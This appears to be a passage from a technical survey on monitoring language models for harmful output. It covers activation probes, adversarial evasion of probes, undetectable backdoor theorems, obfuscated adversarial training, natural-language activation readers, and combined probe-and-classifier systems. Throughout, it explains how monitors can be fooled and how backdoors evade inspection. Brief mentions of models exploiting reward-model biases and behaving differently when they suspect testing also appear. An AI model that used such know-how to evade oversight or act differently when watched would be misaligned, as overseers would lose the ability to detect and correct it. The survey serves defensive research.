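More flexible detectors can have blind spots too. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) studied activation oracles, language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. They trained copies of Qwen3-8B to give clues about a secret word, such as "leaf" or "moon", without revealing it. An oracle trained on the original Qwen3-8B named the secret word exactly in 94% of cases. Oracles trained on a copy with the same secret word named it in only 35%, although they should have had an advantage. Those trained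 on copies with other words reached 71%.

A linear probe on the failing oracles' own activations still identified the word far more often than the 20% expected from guessing among five. Removing some of the oracles' middle-layer training made the right answer more likely again. Part of the probe's success could come from recognising which copy the activations came from, since the experiment used only five words. But the oracles clearly retained information that distinguished the words and failed to put it into their answers, so an auditor who relied on those answers would have missed it.

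*When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows* reports that linear probes kept high recall after models learned to write reasoning that misled a text monitor.

A successful probe shows that the activations contain usable information about the label for the kind of data tested, but not that the model needed that information to produce the text or that every harmful generation contains it. A failed probe is weaker evidence, because another probe or training set may succeed on the same activations. When Wang and colleagues included HarmBench in the training data, probes reached about 99% accuracy on held-out examples from the same datasets. The activations for HarmBench therefore differed from those for harmless instructions, but probes trained on other harmful datasets had not learned the difference.

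## A fixed detector facing inputs chosen to defeat it

The datasets in the last section were sometimes hard for probes, but most of the texts were not written to defeat a particular one. The adversarial reading concerns a company that fixes its probe first and an attacker who then searches for inputs it misses. In *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2026) obtained harmful output from models while probes scored the activations as harmless. Some probe designs were harder to evade than others, and evasion lowered the quality of the output on the complex task of writing database queries.

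This finding refutes the adversarial reading for the probes that failed. Kramár and colleagues' experience with adaptive attacks on the Gemini probes supports the same conclusion. The implications for the other readings and for the linear representation hypothesis are less clear.

### What the finding refutes

Someone who expects a linear probe to catch all harmful output is probably relying on an argument like this:

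1. The model represents harm along one direction in its activations.
2. It can't produce harmful output unless its activations lie far enough along that direction.
3. Training a probe on labelled examples finds that direction.
4. The trained probe therefore flags every harmful generation.

The conclusion is false, so at least one premise is false, but the finding doesn't determine which. If training found the model's direction for harm, harmful output doesn't depend on that direction. If training instead found something that usually accompanies harm, such as a topic or a style of phrasing, the model could still have an undiscovered direction that all harmful output depends on.

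Earlier evidence gives reason to doubt both that harmful output needs the direction and that training finds it. Orgad and colleagues found that the weights for writing harmful text barely overlap with those for recognising it. Wang, Wei and colleagues' probes seem to have learned the grammar of their training prompts.

In either case, a model can produce some harmful output without the direction that a trained probe has found. A defender might lower the threshold to catch this output, but that adds false alarms unless the output still scores higher than all harmless text.

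An input that defeats the detector would not refute the weak form of the linear representation hypothesis, which says only that some features have directions. Harm could be one of those features, and the model could form it readably when it processes ordinary dangerous requests, but the weak form doesn't imply that the model must form it before writing dangerous text. Such an input would not refute the strong form either, because that form covers only features the network uses, and the network may not use a harm feature for writing.

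Linear readability on ordinary data also still holds, because it is a claim about a particular dataset. Lee and colleagues illustrate how much the dataset matters with an example from word vectors. Researchers reported that adding and subtracting vectors from GloVe, an early set of word vectors, solved 75% of analogies such as "man is to woman as king is to what?" On a larger collection of analogies, the same method scored below 30%. The vectors were equally linear in both tests, but the regularity held for only some word pairs.

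An attacker in effect chooses a new dataset of inputs that the probe misses, which doesn't change the probe's results on the old dataset. If a probe catches 90% of ordinary harmful requests, and one in ten harmful requests comes from a user who can always evade it, it still catches 81% of harmful requests overall. The learned-probe reading can therefore be true of a probe even when the adversarial reading is false.

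Obfuscated activations also don't refute the unbounded reading, which allows a detector of any complexity. If an obfuscated activation comes from a text, it almost certainly still differs from the activations of every other text, so a complex enough function could recover the text and classify it as harmful or harmless.

The loss of quality on database queries suggests that some behaviours constrain activations more than others. A request for dangerous advice can be answered acceptably in many wordings and levels of detail, but a database query has to return the right rows, and far fewer outputs do that. If fewer outputs succeed, fewer activations produce a successful output, so an attacker has fewer options for evading the monitor. This fits the earlier point that lowering a probe's score degrades the output more when the probe's weights lie along directions that the output depends on.

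A simpler explanation is that any disturbance hurts performance on hard tasks, whether or not it is aimed at a monitor. Comparing evasion with equally large disturbances that leave the probe's score unchanged would help separate the two explanations. Either way, the loss of quality is useful to a defender. Suppose an attack program has 20 parts that must all work, and a model gets each part right 99% of the time. The whole program then works 82% of the time. If evasion lowers the rate for each part to 95%, the program works only 36% of the time. The quality of loose advice or a hateful message would fall much less.

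### The order of the quantifiers

Another probe could almost certainly have caught each of the cases that got through, but that doesn't help the defender.

Let *x* range over harmful texts, and let *g* range over linear probes that pass every harmless text. The reply asserts the first of these statements, and the simple-probe reading for linear probes requires the second:

$$\forall x\;\exists g:\ g(A(x))=1 \qquad\qquad \exists g\;\forall x:\ g(A(x))=1.$$

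A defender who can choose a probe after seeing the attack has an easier task than one who needs a single probe that works for every attack. Suppose activations are single numbers, with a harmless text at 0 and harmful texts at 1 and −1. A probe that flags everything above 0.5 catches the harmful text at 1, and a probe that flags everything below −0.5 catches the one at −1. No linear probe catches both harmful texts without also flagging the harmless one, because 0 is the average of 1 and −1.

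The first statement almost always holds in high dimensions. *One-Trial Correction of Legacy AI Systems and Stochastic Separation Theorems* (2016) gives a probability of about 0.996 that a linear function can separate one random point from a billion others when all are drawn uniformly from a 50-dimensional ball. *Stochastic Separation Theorems* (2017) extends this to large random sets in which every point is separable from all the rest. Such sets should be typical in high dimensions if the distribution is regular enough.

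Real activations cluster instead of filling a ball evenly, so these figures don't apply to them exactly. But a model with 4,096 dimensions has far more room to separate points than 50 dimensions provide. The result also doesn't depend on the text being harmful, so it would be just as easy to find a linear probe that picks out one cake recipe from a billion other texts.

The order of the quantifiers also limits what an attacker can conclude. The second statement is false only if *every* linear probe misses some harmful text or flags some harmless text. Experiments can test only a few probes, so an attacker who defeats all of those has not shown that the rest would fail.

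A finite set of examples can rule out all linear probes at once. By a classical theorem of convex geometry, if no linear probe in *d* dimensions separates a finite set of harmful points from a finite set of harmless ones, then some group of at most *d* + 2 of those points is already inseparable. In 4,096 dimensions, fully refuting the simple-probe reading for linear probes would therefore take at most 4,098 activations, all produced by real texts. A standard linear program could check whether a given group is inseparable. Cases that defeated one probe may not include such a group, because each case shows only that this probe failed.

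By the same theorem, if every group of 4,098 activations has a linear probe that sorts it correctly, then one linear probe sorts them all correctly. This version of the reply would help the defender. The weaker claim that each case has some probe that catches it isn't enough, because it doesn't guarantee that one probe catches them all.

A defender could also run several probes and flag any text that at least one of them flags. In the example on the line, two probes are enough. But the combination is still a fixed, now nonlinear, detector, and the attacker can search for inputs that every probe misses. Adding a probe for each new miss also adds false alarms, as with the 55 probes of Shah and colleagues.

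A monitor can also choose between probes at random. On the line, a monitor that picks one of the two probes by coin toss catches each harmful text half the time, while any single linear probe that passes the harmless text always misses one of them. This is an instance of the minimax theorem. In a finite game where one side's gain is the other's loss, it doesn't matter who moves first, provided both players can choose at random and the second sees only the first player's odds, not the actual choice.

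Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, use this theorem to determine when one attack can defeat every defender. They call an attack transferable if the same procedure fools all defenders up to a given size and none of them can distinguish its inputs from natural ones. An adversarial defence is a published model, with a rule for flagging suspicious inputs, that withstands every attacker up to a given size. Even if no transferable attack exists, there may be no such defence, because stopping each attack might require a different defender.

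They prove that for classification tasks, one or the other must exist if the party that moves first has roughly the square of its opponents' resources, or about a trillion gates against opponents with circuits of a million. The task must also be learnable by circuits somewhat smaller than the opponents' limit, and every input must have a single correct label, which holds if the policy definitively classifies every text. But the theorem doesn't determine which alternative holds for harmful content, and squaring the opponents' resources is impractical for a probe meant to use little compute.

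The result can fail when an input has many valid answers. Under several cryptographic assumptions, Gluch and colleagues construct a task that has neither a transferable attack nor an adversarial defence when the advantage is slightly less than quadratic. On this artificial task, a defender that does more computation after seeing the input can provably withstand attackers that defeat every model fixed in advance.

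### Tramèr's reduction

Some monitors check for unusual activations instead of harmful ones. If an attacker has to make activations unusual to get past a harm probe, a second detector might catch the attack. Researchers have long proposed similar defenses for image classifiers. An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. Classifying such images correctly is hard, so many researchers tried to build models that could at least reject them.

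Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that this is not much easier. Let *d* be a metric, a measure of distance that obeys the triangle inequality. A detector *f* returns either a class label or ⊥, which means that it rejects the input. It is robust at distance *ε* on an example *x* with true label *y* if

$$f(x)=y \quad\text{and}\quad f(\hat x)\in\{y,\bot\}\ \text{ whenever } d(x,\hat x)\le\varepsilon.$$

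To be robust, a detector must label the original input correctly. It may reject altered versions, but it must never mislabel them. A classifier cannot reject inputs, so to be robust at a given distance it must correctly label every input within that distance of the original.

**Theorem.** Suppose a detector errs on a share *α* of unaltered examples, counting rejections as errors, and fails to be robust at distance *ε* on a share *β*. Then there is a classifier that errs on at most *α* of unaltered examples and fails to be robust at distance *ε*/2 on at most *β*.

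Given an input $\hat x$, the classifier first runs the detector. If the detector returns a label, the classifier returns the same one. If the detector rejects $\hat x$, the classifier searches for an input *x′* within *ε*/2 of $\hat x$ that the detector accepts, and returns the label of *x′*. If there is no such input, the classifier guesses.

On unaltered examples, the classifier is right whenever the detector is, which proves the first part. For the second, take an example *x* on which the detector is robust at distance *ε*, and any $\hat x$ within *ε*/2 of it. If the detector labels $\hat x$, the label must be *y*, because $\hat x$ is also within *ε* of *x*. If it rejects $\hat x$, the search is bound to succeed, since *x* itself is within *ε*/2 and the detector accepts it. The search may find some other input *x′* instead, but by the triangle inequality

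$$d(x,x') \le d(x,\hat x) + d(\hat x,x') \le \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2} = \varepsilon.$$

The detector has not rejected *x′*, and at this distance it can't give a wrong label, so its label is *y*. The classifier is therefore robust at *ε*/2 wherever the detector is robust at *ε*. ∎

Suppose there are two examples on a line, a cat at 0 and a dog at 10. The detector accepts only inputs within 1 of either example, so it is robust at distance 8. It rejects an input at 4. To label that input, the classifier searches within 4 of it (half of 8), from 0 to 8. The only accepted inputs in that range are labelled "cat", so it answers correctly. For an input at 5, the search would run from 1 to 9 and could find either label, but the theorem doesn't cover this input because it is more than 4 away from both examples.

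The classifier is slow because it must search a whole region of inputs, which is generally intractable when the detector is a neural network. But it needs no more training data than the detector did. Tramèr argues that a lack of data rather than of computing power seems to limit robust image classifiers, so even a slow classifier that far outperformed the best existing ones would be surprising. A converse theorem shows how to turn a classifier robust at *ε*/2 into a slow detector robust at *ε*, though possibly with more errors on unaltered examples.

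Tramèr used the theorem to check 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the claimed results implied a classifier far better than any known. One detector for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, claimed 75% accuracy against alterations of up to size 2.9. By the theorem, this implies a classifier with 75% accuracy at size 1.45, where the best known classifier reached 30%. Most of the 14 had been tested only against a fixed set of attacks, not attacks that adapted to them, and later work broke several. Where developers had proved their accuracy figures mathematically, classifiers and detectors matched the theorem closely. For example, a classifier had 39% guaranteed accuracy at one size of alteration, and a detector had 37% at twice that size.

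The theorem is only an analogy for activations that an attacker reaches through text. It applies to any metric, including distance between activations, and would still hold if the search covered only activations that some text produces. But it covers only attacks that stay within a distance *ε* of an original example and leave its correct label unchanged. Someone who wants a dangerous answer can rewrite the request completely, which may move the activations a long way. A very small change, such as replacing one ingredient with another, can also reverse the correct label. Gluch and colleagues note for similar reasons that the reduction doesn't cover their setting, where attackers may send any input.

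An ordinary harm probe also has no reject option. It returns "harmful" or "harmless", so it is already a classifier, and the theorem implies nothing new about it. The analogy fits best when a company adds a detector of unusual activations to a harm probe. The 14 image detectors show that success against a fixed set of attacks is weak evidence that a detector will withstand attacks designed for it. Bailey and colleagues report that obfuscated activations also get past detectors of unusual activations.

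### Filters weaker than the model

Tramèr's theorem ignores computing time, but the main theorem of *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* depends on it, and on cryptographic time-lock puzzles. Anyone can make such a puzzle quickly, but solving it takes a set number of sequential steps, so adding more processors doesn't help. The proof uses a well-known candidate puzzle that requires repeated squaring modulo a product of two large primes.

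Take any source of innocent prompts that is varied enough, and any language model. If the puzzle is secure, there is a second model and a source of adversarial prompts for which all of the following hold:

- the second model behaves like the first on nearly all innocent prompts
- the adversarial prompts make it respond as the first model would to a harmful prompt
- no filter that runs much faster than the model can distinguish the adversarial prompts from the innocent ones noticeably better than by guessing

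The theorem covers filters that are "much faster" than the model, meaning that they take fewer than about $t^{c}$ steps, where *t* is roughly the number of steps the model takes per token and *c* is some constant below 1. If *c* were one half and the model took a trillion steps per token, the theorem would cover filters that take fewer than about a million steps. The paper also proves versions that cover filters with any polynomial running time, but these require the model to cooperate with the attacker by sharing a secret key or publishing a public one.

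Another theorem covers output filters, including ones that run longer than the model. It is less persuasive because its proof also constructs the standard of harm, which counts a text as harmful if it hides a harmful message behind a puzzle that the filter doesn't have time to solve. A human reader would also have to solve the puzzle before they could use the message.

These theorems cover only filters that judge text without access to the model's weights or architecture, and the paper limits its conclusion to such filters, so the results don't apply to probes. A probe can use as little compute as the filters in the main theorem, but it starts from the results of the model's computation. In that theorem, the model has to solve the puzzle before it can follow the hidden instruction. The solution therefore exists somewhere in the model's internal state before the harmful reply begins, and a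 probe at the right place might find it.

If anything, the theorem supports monitoring activations, because text classifiers much smaller than the model are the kind of filter it rules out in the worst case. But it doesn't show that probes succeed where those classifiers fail, since a model might store the solution in a form that a simple probe can't read.

### Detectors with access to the weights

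Other theorems do assume the defender has the model's weights, and so can compute all the activations for a given input. Most of these theorems concern backdoors, which are hidden mechanisms planted by a model's trainer.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, consider a classifier whose trainer keeps a secret key. With the key, the trainer can alter any input slightly and change the classifier's answer. They prove results for two kinds of inspection:

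- If an inspector can only send inputs and see answers, a trainer can plant a backdoor in any classifier. Finding even one input on which the altered and original classifiers differ is computationally infeasible, assuming that secure digital signatures exist.
- If an inspector has all the weights and the training data, a trainer can still plant a backdoor that no efficient algorithm can detect, but only in certain simple networks with one hidden layer of random features. Depending on the type of network, the proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard, or that finding a planted pattern in random data is.

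Suppose a training method produced classifiers that no small change to an input could fool. If a trainer could plant an undetectable backdoor with that method, the trainer could also produce a classifier that is vulnerable on every input. No efficient test could tell the two apart, so none could certify that a classifier is robust.

Later work has extended the result to larger networks. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) covers a class of neural networks and language models whose weights are open to inspection. However, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that in the 2024 paper even the models without a backdoor must contain obfuscated circuits, which are programs scrambled so that nobody can understand them. They also criticise one of Goldwasser and colleagues'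 lattice-based constructions because someone without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides.

Bogdanov and colleagues prove that a trainer can plant a backdoor that no test can reliably detect, even with unlimited computing power, in deep networks that meet three conditions. The first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, the inputs are whole numbers in a limited range, and the remaining layers never stretch or shrink distances by much. If the first layer compresses *n* numbers to *m*, any test's advantage over guessing is at most about $\sqrt{m/n}$, apart from logarithmic factors. For a million numbers compressed to 100, that is about 1%.

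This backdoor is a secret vector *z* such that *x* and *x* + *z* give almost the same output for every input *x*. The network therefore has a great many such pairs, but under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody without *z* can efficiently find two inputs whose outputs are nearly as close. The conditions for this backdoor are more natural than obfuscated circuits, but an ordinary language model doesn't meet them because it starts with a trained embedding table, not a fixed random matrix.

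All these inspectors examine a model without knowing which input will set off the backdoor. A monitor has an easier job, because it sees the input. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, define a game for this situation:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a function *f* from some class. Every function in the class answers yes or no.
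2. Chance picks a trigger *x\** from the distribution.
3. The attacker chooses another function *f\** from the class that differs from *f* at the trigger, but on no more than a share *η* of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either *f* with a random input or *f\** with the trigger, including a complete description of the function, and has to decide which.

With unlimited computing power, the defender's success depends on the VC dimension of the class. This is the largest number of inputs to which functions in the class can give every possible combination of answers. For linear probes on 4,096 dimensions, it is 4,097. Christiano and colleagues prove that the defender's best chance of winning is

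$$\max\big(\tfrac12,\ 1-\Theta(\mathrm{VC}\cdot\eta)\big),$$

where Θ hides a constant factor. The defender can be nearly certain of winning only if *η* is much smaller than 1/VC. For a class with a VC dimension of a billion, the backdoored function has to differ from the original on far fewer than one input in a billion. The defence relearns the function several times from small random samples and checks whether most of the relearned versions agree with its answer on the suspicious input.

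A detector with limited computing power can defend any class of functions that can be learned efficiently. But suppose that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse, and that a program can be scrambled so that nobody can distinguish it from any other scrambled program of the same size and behaviour. Then no polynomial-time detector can do noticeably better than guessing on circuits of polynomial size. Unlike the theorem on filters, this result covers probes, because the detector has the whole circuit and the input and can compute every intermediate value.

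Christiano and colleagues also give a case where inspecting the internal computation works very well. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to its input until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. If inputs are uniformly random bit strings, a defender can catch backdoors in trees of moderate size just by checking how many tests the tree applied.

Suppose the original tree and the backdoored tree each have at most 1,000 leaves and differ on at most one input in 2⁴⁰. A leaf that is 20 or more questions deep receives at most one random input in 2²⁰, so all such leaves in a tree together receive at most about 0.1% of random inputs. At the trigger, the two trees reach leaves with different answers, so they disagree on every input that reaches both of those leaves. They would disagree too often unless the depths of the two leaves added up to at least 40. The original tree almost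 always reaches the trigger's leaf in fewer than 20 questions, so the backdoored tree must need more than 20. A defender who flags every input that takes the backdoored tree 20 or more questions therefore wrongly flags at most about 0.1% of ordinary inputs and misses at most about 0.1% of triggers.

This success doesn't extend even to simple logical formulas if the defender checks each part separately. Christiano and colleagues give an example, found by Thomas Read, of a formula that differs from a harmless one on a single input, the trigger. On random data, each possible combination of inputs occurs at each logic gate at least one-eighth of the time. A monitor that looks for rare values at individual gates therefore can't detect the trigger. If the defender first rewrites the formula in an equivalent form, one part of it is active only on inputs as rare as the trigger. Whether a simple check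 can find this trace thus depends on how the formula is written.

These theorems show that no efficient detector works for every model in a very broad class, but they don't show that detectors fail on any particular model that ordinary training produces. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* defends its contrived models by comparing them to weaknesses in security research that looked artificial but later led to real attacks. In 2016, for instance, thieves used one such weakness to take more than 60 million dollars from contracts on the Ethereum network.

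The comparison is fair when an opponent can design the system. This can happen when a company runs a model trained by someone else, so the results on backdoors are relevant there, although they don't yet cover the model's architecture. The comparison is weaker when a company monitors its own model, because the attacker chooses only the prompts. In that case, something in training would have to hide the harmful computation without anyone intending it.

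Christiano and colleagues consider that possibility because they worry about models that behave well when subtle cues indicate that they are in training, and badly when those cues are absent. They think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their scrambled circuits, but find it more plausible that trained networks are obfuscated in a looser sense, since researchers already struggle to reverse-engineer them. They also point out that a developer has information that the defender in their game lacks, including the training data and the training process. Even in their impossibility proof, a defender who had the secret key the attacker used to build the backdoored circuit could easily detect the trigger.

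## Whether training or design can tie harmful output to a readable trace

A company that monitors its own model controls both the model's weights and the monitor's design. Even if harmful output doesn't naturally require a readable pattern in the activations, the company might be able to create that requirement.

### Training the model to stay readable

A monitoring team normally leaves the model alone and fits a probe to it. Obfuscated adversarial training, which Bailey and colleagues proposed, does the reverse. The team first trains a probe *g* to separate harmful activations from harmless ones, then freezes it. An automated search looks for disturbances *δ* to harmful prompts that make the probe score them as harmless, and training changes the model's weights *θ* so that the probe flags those prompts anyway. The search and the training alternate many times. In outline, the goal is

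$$\min_\theta\ \max_\delta\ \ell\big(g(A_\theta(x+\delta)),\,1\big),$$

where *x* is a harmful prompt and *ℓ* is the penalty for missing it. Bailey and colleagues report that the method increases the amount of searching it takes to get past the probe.

In 2026, a researcher took apart two small Llama 3.2 models trained in this way, with 1 and 3 billion parameters. Each had six linear probes at different layers, with a threshold that let through 1% false alarms. The researcher tested them with inputs optimised for a harmful reply, and rated the replies with an automated harm score from 0 to 1. When the optimisation ignored the probes, they flagged every reply. When it also tried to lower their scores, they did much worse:

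| Optimisation steps | Flagged, 1B model | Harm score | Flagged, 3B model | Harm score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 21.7% | 0.68 | 61.7% | 0.77 |
| 64 | 1.7% | 0.73 | 35.0% | 0.76 |
| 128 | 0% | 0.77 | 13.3% | 0.76 |
| 256 | 0% | 0.81 | 0% | 0.81 |

The researcher concludes that the training makes evasion harder but still possible. That evasion remains possible is well supported for these two models. The claim that training makes it harder rests mainly on Bailey and colleagues' own experiments, because the 2026 analysis had no comparison models without the training. The analysis also used only 20 harmful prompts and one training run per model. Its test inputs were altered embeddings, which an ordinary user can't send, so some of the resulting activations may be ones that no text produces.

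The analysis is more useful for explaining why the gap stays open. Training had stored its changes in small add-on matrices. The matrices that write to the residual stream lined up with the probes' directions 15 to 33 times as well as random matrices would. Deleting the part of them that lay along those directions lowered the probe scores in every test. At 32 steps, it cut detection by about 11 percentage points in the smaller model and 8 in the larger. So training had added a signal that the monitor could read.

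But the same deletion changed the harm score by at most about 0.03. The model forms the signal but hardly uses it to write harmful text, so optimisation can weaken the signal while the text stays just as harmful. The signal also seems to reflect the request more than the reply. On plain harmful prompts, which the models mostly refused, the probes still flagged 95% and 100% of cases.

### Reading what the output depends on

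A monitor would be much harder to evade if its score couldn't fall without the output changing. The row-space condition describes this for small changes at a single activation. A real monitor would have to satisfy the condition at every activation the model can reach. Because the Jacobian *J* varies between activations, one fixed set of probe weights is unlikely to do so.

A nonlinear score can do it. Let *s(h)* = *φ(o(h))*, where *o(h)* is the list of output scores and *φ* is any smooth function. By the chain rule,

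$$\nabla s(h) = J(h)^\top\,\nabla\varphi(o(h)),$$

which is a weighted sum of the rows of *J* at every *h*.

Unfortunately, there is little else that works. Suppose the gradient of *s* lies in the row space of *J* at every activation, and move *h* along a smooth path on which the output stays constant. Then $J\dot h = 0$ all along the path, so

$$\frac{ds}{dt} = \nabla s\cdot\dot h = (J^\top a)\cdot\dot h = a\cdot(J\dot h) = 0.$$

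The score therefore can't change either. If such a path connects two activations that give the same output, they must get the same score, so *s* is essentially a function of the output.

Tying a monitor's score fully to the model's output probabilities would make activation monitoring less useful, since the score could be computed from those probabilities alone. The monitor would still detect some things that a reader of the finished text would miss, such as the model giving a dangerous word a 40% chance and then sampling a different one. But it would lose whatever a middle-layer probe can pick up that the output probabilities don't reveal, including the harmful request behind a refusal.

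A partial version, in which the score depends strongly but not completely on the output, could still be useful. The monitor would have to cover the whole computation. If a probe reads layer 20 only at the current position, an attention head in layer 25 can fetch a detail from an earlier position that the probe didn't read. To avoid missing such details, the monitor has to read layer 20 at every position so far, because the later layers compute everything from those states. Gemini's production probes do read many positions, but combining them into one score discards most of the information the later layers could use.

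The output also has to include every later token, which makes the condition easier to meet but less useful, because almost any small change of wording then counts. A defender needs the harm to fall, but *J* measures only changes in the scores for words. In the two Llama models, hiding reduced the harm only slightly. At 256 steps, bringing detection down from 100% to zero lowered the harm score by less than 0.05.

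### Descriptions and single neurons

Both of these approaches start with a chosen concept, so they can miss kinds of harm that nobody thought to label. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a reader with no fixed list of concepts. It consists of two language models. The verbaliser takes one activation and writes a description of it in ordinary language. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards the verbaliser when the rebuilt vector $\hat h$ is close to the original *h*, and measures success by the fraction of variance explained,

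$$\text{FVE} = 1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2},$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. Always guessing the average gives 0 and perfect reconstruction gives 1. The versions for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The descriptions seem to reflect what the model computes. When Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the description at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, edited related words, and turned the difference into a steering vector. The model's line changed accordingly in about half of their attempts. In safety tests, descriptions also mentioned a suspicion of being tested that the model never wrote down.

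A description could score well on reconstruction and still omit a harm feature completely. The error along any single direction in activation space can't exceed the total error, which is a share 1 − FVE of the total variance. So the description has to preserve something about a direction only if that direction carries more than this share. At an FVE of 0.7, this threshold is 30% of the total variance, while an average direction in a 4,096-dimensional space carries about 0.02%.

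Harmful text is also rare. If it accounts for one activation in 10,000, and those activations vary about as much as the rest, complete failure on all of them would lower the FVE by less than 0.0001.

Perfect reconstruction would not guarantee a readable description either, because the two models could develop a private code. Some early runs started without training on ordinary summaries, and they ended in garbled text even as reconstruction improved. In the final versions, paraphrasing a description, shuffling its points or translating it into French hardly reduced the FVE, which is good evidence against such a code.

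False statements are a bigger problem in practice. The descriptions often made false claims about the input text, and more training didn't help. They were more reliable about broad themes than about names or quotations. Claims about the model's own thinking can't be checked against anything. For this reason, *how robust are natural language autoencoders*, which tests the method by starting it from bad guesses, calls its better starting guesses "plausible" rather than "true". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also worry that some information, such as a backdoor's trigger, may be in the activations in a form that a verbaliser can't put into words.

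The descriptions also depend on which layer the verbaliser reads. In an audit of a model trained to exploit its reward model's biases, descriptions from a layer just before the midpoint included the general concept of reward-model bias, while those from a layer two-thirds of the way through included only particular biases. The method also takes far too much computation for live monitoring. Each description is about 500 tokens long, so covering every position of a 500-token reply would take about 250,000 tokens. The method is better suited to an auditor who wants ideas about a strange transcript and can test them by other means.

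Using single neurons is an alternative that takes far fewer resources. A neuron in a feed-forward block computes one number, multiplies a fixed vector by it, and adds the result to the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used neurons in open models as detectors without any training or labelled examples. They chose each neuron by the passages that activate it most and by what it contributes to the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than trained classifiers.

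Looking at what a neuron contributes clears up some confusing cases. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel of John, and in both cases it promotes the word "John". Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, likewise describe neurons as sparse, predictable and easy to summarize.

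A detector that reads neurons also keeps working after the rotations that can ruin a probe on the residual stream, because those rotations leave every neuron's value exactly the same.

No single neuron is likely to be a necessary signature of harmful output. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. If dangerous facts are stored in the same way, the model could state one while any given neuron stayed inactive. They also tested methods meant to make models unlearn hazardous knowledge, and most seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Obfuscated adversarial training could have a similar problem, because it might change what a test can detect without changing what the model can do.

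### The text the user receives

If a reply does harm by telling the reader something, that information has to be in the reply, and this is the one trace that is unavoidable. An attacker may be able to vary the activations that produce a working set of instructions almost without limit, but a reply that leaves out the instructions is useless to them. No comparable argument shows that a harmful reply must involve any fixed direction in the activations.

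This makes the trace unavoidable, but a given classifier may still miss it. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* reports that the specialised monitoring products it tested performed poorly. Its benchmark varies how harmful a request is separately from how adversarial its wording is, so a monitor has to flag harmful content even when the wording is convoluted and allow harmless questions that are worded like jailbreaks.

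Disguised text is the hardest case. Suppose a user and a model agree on a code in which kitchen ingredients stand for chemicals. The reply then looks like a recipe, and a classifier that sees only the reply cannot tell that it isn't one. But the model needs the code to write the reply, and it can get the code only from its weights or the conversation so far, because its random draws end up in the text. A classifier that has the whole conversation and is as capable as the model therefore has all the information the model had, though it may lack the computation to use it. This is again a question of usable information, and the theorem on filters shows that a text filter much weaker than the model can fail completely in the worst case.

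If the user also withholds part of the meaning from the model, for example by asking about "the liquid" without naming it, neither kind of monitor can recover that part.

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++, from January 2026, uses exchange classifiers, which judge a reply together with the conversation that led to it. The previous system judged outputs in isolation, so it was vulnerable to disguised replies. Running a capable exchange classifier on everything would take a lot of compute, so it judges only what a first-stage linear probe flags. Anthropic reports that the complete system uses about a fortieth of the compute needed to run the exchange classifier alone and refuses 0.05% of production traffic. In more than 1,700 hours of attacks, hired testers had not found a universal jailbreak, a single method that extracts detailed answers to most harmful questions.

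Probes and text classifiers make a good pair because they fail for different reasons. The probe can be fooled by activations that leave the text just as harmful. The text classifier can be fooled by a disguise that the model itself had to understand, so the model may well represent the plain meaning internally. (Chua and colleagues found the harmfulness signal weaker for requests disguised as code, but it was still there.)

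The error rates depend heavily on how the two are combined. Suppose each misses 10% of an attacker's attempts and wrongly flags 1% of harmless texts, and that their errors are independent.

| Rule | Attacks caught | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Flag if either does | 99% | 1.99% |
| Flag only if both do | 81% | 0.01% |

In a strict cascade, the text classifier checks only the traffic that the probe flags, so an attacker who can evade the probe can evade the whole system. The probe therefore needs a low threshold, and some traffic should go to the text classifier whatever the probe's score. Anthropic also combines the scores of probes and text classifiers, which it says improves robustness. The errors of the two kinds of monitor are not independent, though, because both respond to explicit wording, so mild wording can get past both.

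The argument is also harder to apply when a plan is spread over many conversations, because the harm is in the combined text the user received and each piece may be harmless on its own. The monitor then has to compare conversations, which is difficult if the company doesn't keep them. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*, describes Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a tool that entered public beta in November. It looks for misuse spread across many requests while the conversations stay in the customer's own cloud.

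### Asking the model afterwards

Anthropic also has a monitor that uses both the text and the internal states. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) add a short hidden instruction after each of Claude's replies, asking it to assess the safety of the conversation. Claude then states whether the request was potentially harmful, what kind of harm it involved, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused.

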